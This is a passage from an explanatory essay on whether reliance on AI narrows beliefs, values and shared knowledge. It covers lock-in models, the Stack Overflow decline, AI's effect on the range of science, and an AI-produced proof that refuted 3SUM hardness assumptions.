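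*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), presents a different theory, in which people talk to each other. Each person begins with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of those she listens to. A model trains on everyone's current beliefs, and people include its output in their averages. No new evidence arrives, so the best possible outcome is a consensus that gives everyone's starting evidence equal weight.

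A divided society falls short of this even without AI. If a majority group makes up two thirds of the population, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the majority's evidence gets about 78 per cent of the weight. A model that updates quickly learns these skewed beliefs and repeats them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider societies with different levels of segregation and reliance on AI. They prove that if the model updates faster than a certain speed, no range of training weights lets every one of these societies do better than it would without a model. If the model updates slowly enough, some weights do.

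Giving more weight to the minority does not reliably improve the consensus. When both groups rely on the model equally and only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but can make the consensus worse at low or high levels. Separate models, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of a topic, do better than no model if those people also rely most on the model for their topic.

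These results suggest that developers could reduce the risk by retraining less often on users' views or by keeping specialised sources separate. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the results for simplified societies and do not test them on data.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in natural language, using GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The starting beliefs came from Reddit debates on four subjects, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave an opinion, and then each person updated their belief.

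In all four debates the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One debate was about whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions began in two camps, with an average near the middle of the scale, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9.

The instructions probably contributed to this result. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, asked for a belief in fewer than ten words, and required an "unambiguous stance". They also told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, so rare views could easily disappear with little chance of new ones emerging. The simulation shows beliefs converging, but it does not test whether good evidence could dislodge them, because the simulated people received no new evidence.

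Language models are also poor at simulating how people change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three subjects. None of the models reproduced people's initial positions. When the models had to start from positions they had generated themselves, none reproduced the way people changed their positions either. Qiu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from real Reddit posts, but every later round built on generated beliefs.

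### What ChatGPT users talked about

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. The collection contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They used a language model to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "guided meditation", and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

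They measured diversity by picking pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest branch of the concept tree that contained both. The score is 1 if that branch is always the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if that branch always held 1,000 of them.

Over time, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell with both models. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains why the trends in value-laden concepts differed between the models.

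They then used a method called regression kink design to examine the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The method fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly where the curves meet. For example, diversity might fall by 0.001 a week before a switch and by 0.003 a week afterwards. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses chatbots, should not change the slope abruptly on exactly that day.

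On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test. The evidence was fairly consistent across other measures for one GPT-4 switch and one GPT-3.5 switch, but ambiguous for the other GPT-3.5 switch.

The website might also have attracted different people after each switch. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users and controlled for language, time and other factors. All six tests pointed towards lower diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. Those two used measures that ignore how closely related topics are, so the researchers had treated them as secondary. The result for their main measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

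If the trend in what users write changes on the day a new model version replaces the old one, and nothing else changed that day, this is evidence that the new version affected what people wrote, but it does not show why. The new version might have given longer answers, refused more requests or been better at certain tasks, any of which could change what users talked about. For the lock-in hypothesis to explain the change, earlier versions must have changed users' beliefs, those beliefs must have entered the training data, and the new version must have passed them on. To test this, a developer could train two versions that differed only in whether they learned from recent users, then assign people to them at random.

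Diversity of concepts is also different from diversity of belief. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate might mention the same concepts, and a group that came to agree about abortion might still discuss it as often as before. Qiu and colleagues treat the loss of diversity as an early sign of lock-in and describe their evidence as preliminary. The evidence is consistent with a feedback loop, but model versions that narrowed conversations for reasons unrelated to a loop could have produced the same data.

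### Training models to recognise repeated evidence

If double counting drives the loop, a model that could tell new evidence from old would weaken it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to do this. They gave the models sets of invented reports, each labelled as containing a new observation or repeating an earlier one. The training penalised a model for changing its answer after a repetition, or for changing it too much or too little after a new observation.

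Without this training, eight further reports of the same evidence shifted the models' answers by an average of 1.0 to 1.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a probability of 50 per cent to about 73 to 75 per cent. With the training, the shift was only enough to reach 52 or 53 per cent. The models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41 to 44 per cent, so they were not simply ignoring everything.

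Huang and colleagues then simulated a loop in which people repeated the model's answers more often when it was more confident. Over three rounds, the training reduced unwarranted changes in the model's answers, and its errors when new evidence later arrived, by 65 to 91 per cent.

The threshold in the lock-in model depends on the product of the two kinds of trust, so an AI model that stopped counting evidence that originally came from itself could break the loop even if people kept trusting it. But the AI models in this experiment had access to the source of each report, which most web pages and conversations do not record. A person who says that a remedy works may not remember whether she learned it from experience, a friend or a chatbot.

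### Values fixed for generations

Some philosophers and AI researchers fear value lock-in, in which AI fixes a society's values for generations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites Toby Ord and William MacAskill for this idea. It distinguishes their concern from the more immediate one that an AI system might hold a single person to one set of preferences while she uses it.

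*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that moral attitudes on many issues have shifted within a few decades, and argues that moral development is unlikely to be complete. People today may be doing something that their descendants will condemn. If powerful AI spreads present values before people have time to examine them, it could spread moral mistakes too.

*ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current preference training passes on the moral blind spots of the people who rate a model's answers. If developers in 1750 had trained a chatbot on the ratings of slave owners, it would probably have defended slavery. In reality, people campaigned against slavery and changed the prevailing view. Such campaigns might be less likely to succeed if most people took advice from AI systems that kept repeating the old view.

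Saha and colleagues found that language models underestimate how far opinion has moved, which makes the concern more plausible, although the models they tested were only predicting survey answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a personal assistant that filters information and makes choices according to an individual user's current values may keep her from experiences that would have changed them. For example, a young man's assistant might never suggest the volunteer work that would have led him to see poverty differently.

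Several forces work against lock-in. Developers often replace their models and can change the values they train into them, as they seem to have done when the direction of hiring bias reversed between model generations. Companies and countries disagree about which values to choose. Users can ask a chatbot for the best case against their own views. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that people learning to use chatbots in more ways may explain why diversity sometimes rose.

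Some of these forces could weaken. Replacing models often does little good if every new model learns from the same kind of ratings, and a government that controlled the leading models could use retraining to keep values fixed. Chatbots in their present form have existed for only about four years, which is too short a time to tell whether they hold values in place for generations. The reason for concern is that the harm would be severe, and hard to reverse because the people who might object would have grown up with the same systems.

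*ProgressGym* proposes a remedy called progress alignment, in which models learn from historical data how moral views change. Its tests measure whether a model can follow changing values, predict the next changes, and manage the loop between its own values and people's. As with election forecasts, predicting a change could help bring it about. If a widely used model acted on its prediction of future morality, it could help make the prediction come true, whether or not the change was an improvement. Someone would also have to use present values to decide which past changes counted as progress.

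## Whether reliance on AI narrows knowledge and discovery

Reliance on AI can also narrow knowledge by reducing what people share publicly. A programmer who met an unusual error in 2015 might have asked about it on a public forum, where the answer would have helped the next person with the same error and any model later trained on the forum. If she asks a chatbot today, she may get a better answer, but it won't be added to the forum. If enough people do the same, later readers and models will have less to learn from, especially about rare problems.

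### When the common answer is cheap

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) describes a process in which people use a narrower range of information over time and also come to see a narrower range as worth looking for. A document may survive in an archive but go unused because everyone decides it isn't worth the trip.

His simulation represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to learn something in the traditional way, learn it with less effort from AI, or learn nothing. Traditional learning draws a point from anywhere on the curve. AI draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out more than two fifths of the curve. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent points.

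People gain in proportion to how far their own point moves public knowledge towards the truth, much as an inventor profits from a patent. They cannot know this gain in advance, so they estimate it from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, assumes that current public knowledge covers everything there is to know, and searches only within it.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves with no overlap. After nine generations the gap was 0.09 when AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. (He describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but these figures make it about 4.4 times.)

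Self-interest can limit the damage. If most people rely on AI, few explore the tails, so a point from the tails changes public knowledge more and brings a larger reward. People who notice this return to traditional learning. In the simulation, this limited the damage most when people updated their estimates quickly and AI was only slightly cheaper. The damage was also minimal when AI covered two standard deviations on either side of the centre. Public knowledge kept narrowing only when the simulation included new generations, who did not know that there had once been more to find. Without them, it lost some of its tails but did not keep narrowing.

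Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and nobody has measured where the cut-off lies for a real model. The cut-off can also depend on the question. When he asked four models which philosophers had written about human well-being, they mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the African concept of ubuntu 126 times. Asking about one region of the world at a time made the answers much more even.

Easy copying may fail to help a group even if nobody forgets anything. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988, in a result now called Rogers' paradox. Suppose a farmer who works out for herself which crop to plant earns 10 but spends 4 finding out, leaving her 6. Copying a neighbour is free, but the neighbour's choice may be out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people with fresh information and earn perhaps 9. As more farmers copy, more of them copy old choices, until copying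 also earns only 6. The average farmer is then no better off than if copying were impossible.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained, but it disappeared when people could work out the answer for themselves after a copied answer failed.

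### A common stock that nobody is paid to maintain

Peterson's simulated people profit from improving public knowledge, but a programmer who posts the solution to a rare bug usually earns nothing from the strangers who use it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model based on this lack of reward.

In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns something of both. She benefits from understanding her own patient, but her small addition to general knowledge mostly helps other people, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to study. When AI gives her advice about the patient, her decisions improve, but she has less reason to study. General knowledge then grows more slowly, while new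 diseases and treatments keep making it out of date.

If X is the precision of general knowledge and E is the amount that everyone's study adds in one period, the precision in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + Σ²,

where Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Suppose X and E are both 1 and Σ² is 0.5. Then X′ is also 1, because study exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI advice cuts E to 0.5, precision falls to 0.86 in the next period, and would settle at 0.78 if people kept studying that much. But in the model they study even less, because details about a case are less useful to someone who knows less about the disease.

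Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how strongly people respond to the reward for studying. If the reward for a little more study falls by 10 per cent, people study 10 per cent less when ε is 1 and 41 per cent less when ε is 5.

The critical value of ε is 4. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is close to zero, keeping it steady takes an amount of study proportional to X², but people choose an amount proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, the amount they choose shrinks faster than the amount required, so a small stock dwindles to nothing. A larger stock can survive, but if AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting point. If ε is below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero.

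In the model, more accurate AI can make people better off in the long run up to a point, beyond which it makes them worse off. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a policy that would start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let general knowledge recover, and then permanently cap their accuracy. Better ways to pool what people learn, such as open repositories and public forums, help at any level of AI accuracy.

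*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure ε, and argues that deliberately imprecise AI would be politically and commercially unworkable in most cases. It also doubts their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where AI-generated data preserve some general knowledge even if people stop studying.

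The total collapse also requires that advice about a case be worthless to someone without general knowledge. That assumption is too strong for many decisions, since a patient can benefit from the right drug without knowing how it works. These objections still leave room for the more modest claim that when private answers are easy to get, people may contribute less to shared knowledge than would be good for everyone. Researchers can use records from public forums to test the first part of this claim, that people contribute less.

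### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers have asked and answered questions since 2008. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites before and after ChatGPT's release. The Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault covered the same subjects, but ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The other two sites were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

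The comparison removes changes that affected all five sites. For example, if posts fell by 24 per cent on Stack Overflow and 10 per cent elsewhere, Stack Overflow would have 0.76/0.90, or 84 per cent, of the posts expected without ChatGPT, a relative fall of 16 per cent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a relative fall of that size for the first six months. The gap widened to about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect may have been larger.

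The site was already shrinking before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not cause all of the decline. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 7,000 a year, and then by another 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Posts received about as many votes as before, so ChatGPT was not replacing only poor questions. The decline was larger for widely used programming languages, on which models had more training data.

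Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports what has happened since, using the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of new questions has fallen by 99 per cent since ChatGPT's release. The counts exclude deleted questions, and moderators have had more time to delete older ones, so the real fall is probably steeper. These later figures have no comparison group, so they do not show how much of the fall AI caused. Losing users can also lead a forum to lose more of them, because a question is less likely to get an answer when fewer experts visit.

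*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that Reddit, which people use more to socialise, had no comparable decline. This counts against the idea that people were simply leaving online communities. In the paper's own analysis of questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic questions fell from 33 per cent before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Questions also shifted from the most common subjects towards those that had few questions before ChatGPT.

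That shift fits Peterson's idea that people will concentrate on whatever AI covers badly. But when the total shrinks this much, the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200, a smaller proportional drop than for easier questions.

Wikipedia and GitHub show signs of the same change. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues showing that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT was a good substitute. On GitHub, where programmers share and review code, *Coding Alone?* found that how much people produced had become less closely linked to how much they took part in public discussion and review. Exchanges that connected different projects declined less than others.

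A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) disputed reports of the site's death, arguing that the way people get knowledge has changed but the knowledge has not been lost. This is fair for the old answers, which are still online, but less convincing for problems that first appeared in 2026, because programmers may now solve them without leaving a public record.

Some of that knowledge still exists in users' conversations with AI. An AI company can learn from its users' questions and from whether the suggested code worked. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only the company can use those conversations, so knowledge that was once public becomes its private data.

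Nobody has shown that the missing posts made later models worse, and models became much better at programming while posting on the forum fell sharply. Models can also learn from manuals and by running code. Researchers could look for harm by testing whether models do worse on software libraries released since 2023 that programmers did not discuss widely in public than on equally complex ones that they did.

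### Which questions scientists study

Scientists still have strong reasons to publish, so AI is more likely to change what they study than to reduce how much they contribute. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* accepted for publication. They used a language model to search 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 for research that used AI, and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

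Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These differences could partly be due to more ambitious or better-funded scientists adopting AI first. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

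The researchers measured the range of topics by drawing random batches of papers and using embeddings (numbers that represent each paper's content) to calculate how widely each batch was spread. The spread was typically 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of the narrower fields.

The most likely reason is the availability of data. A biologist with three years of funding could train a model on thousands of protein structures that others have already measured, or spend those years collecting the first measurements of something new. The first project is more likely to produce papers before the money runs out. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, but had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or the impact of its earlier research. They worry that questions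 about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, will be neglected.

This could become a loop like the one in policing, where officers collect more records from the areas they already patrol. Research on a data-rich subject would produce more data, which would make the next model better at that subject and attract more scientists to it. Hao and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

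The narrower range has other possible explanations. Any research tool suits some questions better than others, so papers that use electron microscopes might also cover a narrower range than papers that do not. Comparing AI with other new tools would show whether it is unusual. Papers that use AI also share terms such as "neural network", which could cause the software that measures similarity to rate studies of unrelated subjects as similar.

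The 4.63 per cent also does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed, although Hao and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. Adding a small, tightly grouped set of papers to a large and varied one does not make the whole less varied. Science would narrow only if scientists left other subjects for those that suit AI, and comparing the two kinds of paper cannot show whether they did.

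Hao and colleagues found that papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than papers citing other work, so individual AI papers did not lead to narrower research. But papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think this means that many scientists work on the same popular result without building on each other's work. Most of their data predate chatbots, and they call their results for generative AI preliminary.

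*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (Liu Xia 刘霞, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 400,000 articles in the Web of Science, a database of academic journals. The analysis found that after ChatGPT's release, individual authors published more articles, and the articles became more alike in content and style. The style may have become more similar because authors used the same models to polish their prose. Authors who publish more may also be dividing one project into several related articles, which would make content more alike even if the range of projects stayed the same.

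Greater similarity within a field may still help scientists combine ideas across fields. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites research by Uzzi and colleagues showing that high-impact papers tend to combine mostly conventional ideas with a few unusual ones. But scientists can only make such combinations if someone still produces the unusual ideas.

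### Vallor's mirror and the 3SUM problem

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors because they learn patterns from records of what people have done and reflect them back, enlarging some and leaving out whatever the records lack. When people use these reflections to decide what to do next, they carry past patterns into the future. Vallor thinks this is especially dangerous now because problems such as climate change require new values and institutions. Drawing on José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to keep making themselves, she argues that people who look to AI for guidance may stop doing so.

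The hiring models that copied past discrimination fit this description well. But language models' hiring bias later changed direction, apparently because developers changed the training, so past data alone does not determine what a model will do. Mathematics is a harder test, because a model can produce an answer that contradicts what experts have long assumed.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had generally assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent was 3. Many other results depended on these assumptions, usually by showing that if 3SUM is this hard, then another problem is too.

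*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions in October 2026. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The exponents fell to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because it disproved a widely held belief.

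A system that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training data would have said that both assumptions were probably true. The proof therefore refutes the strongest version of the mirror argument, that AI can only return what people already think. Replying that the proof must have combined existing methods would not save that version, because human proofs do that too, and if "the past" includes everything anyone could derive from it, the argument no longer rules anything out. The proof also weakens the economic model's assumption that AI cannot add to general knowledge.

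Developers can reward a model for a correct proof whatever people believed beforehand, but they have no comparable check for whether a question is worth asking or an aim is worth pursuing.

New answers do raise some new questions. Computer scientists now have to ask how far the two exponents can fall, which results that relied on the old assumptions are still true, and what to assume instead. These questions follow from the answer, and a model could probably list them. But anyone asking them still takes for granted that the number of steps is what to study. People chose that measure when they founded the field, and people also chose 3SUM as a problem that mattered.

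Proof is even less able to settle questions of value. The people who campaigned against slavery changed what others regarded as wrong, rather than solving a problem their society had already agreed on. A language model can write an argument for an unfamiliar value, but the 3SUM result is not evidence either way about whether it can tell if the value is a good one. Vallor's concern about aims and values therefore remains serious, but she has not shown that AI could never contribute new ones. Much depends on what developers reward and on whether people keep asking their own questions.

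Hao and colleagues conclude that AI has so far encouraged scientists to solve known problems more than to find new ones, which is some reason for concern. They inferred this from the range of topics and patterns of citation, and did not count new problems directly. For 3SUM, researchers could compare how many new kinds of problem appear in computer science in the years before and after the proof, and record whether a person or a model proposed each one.
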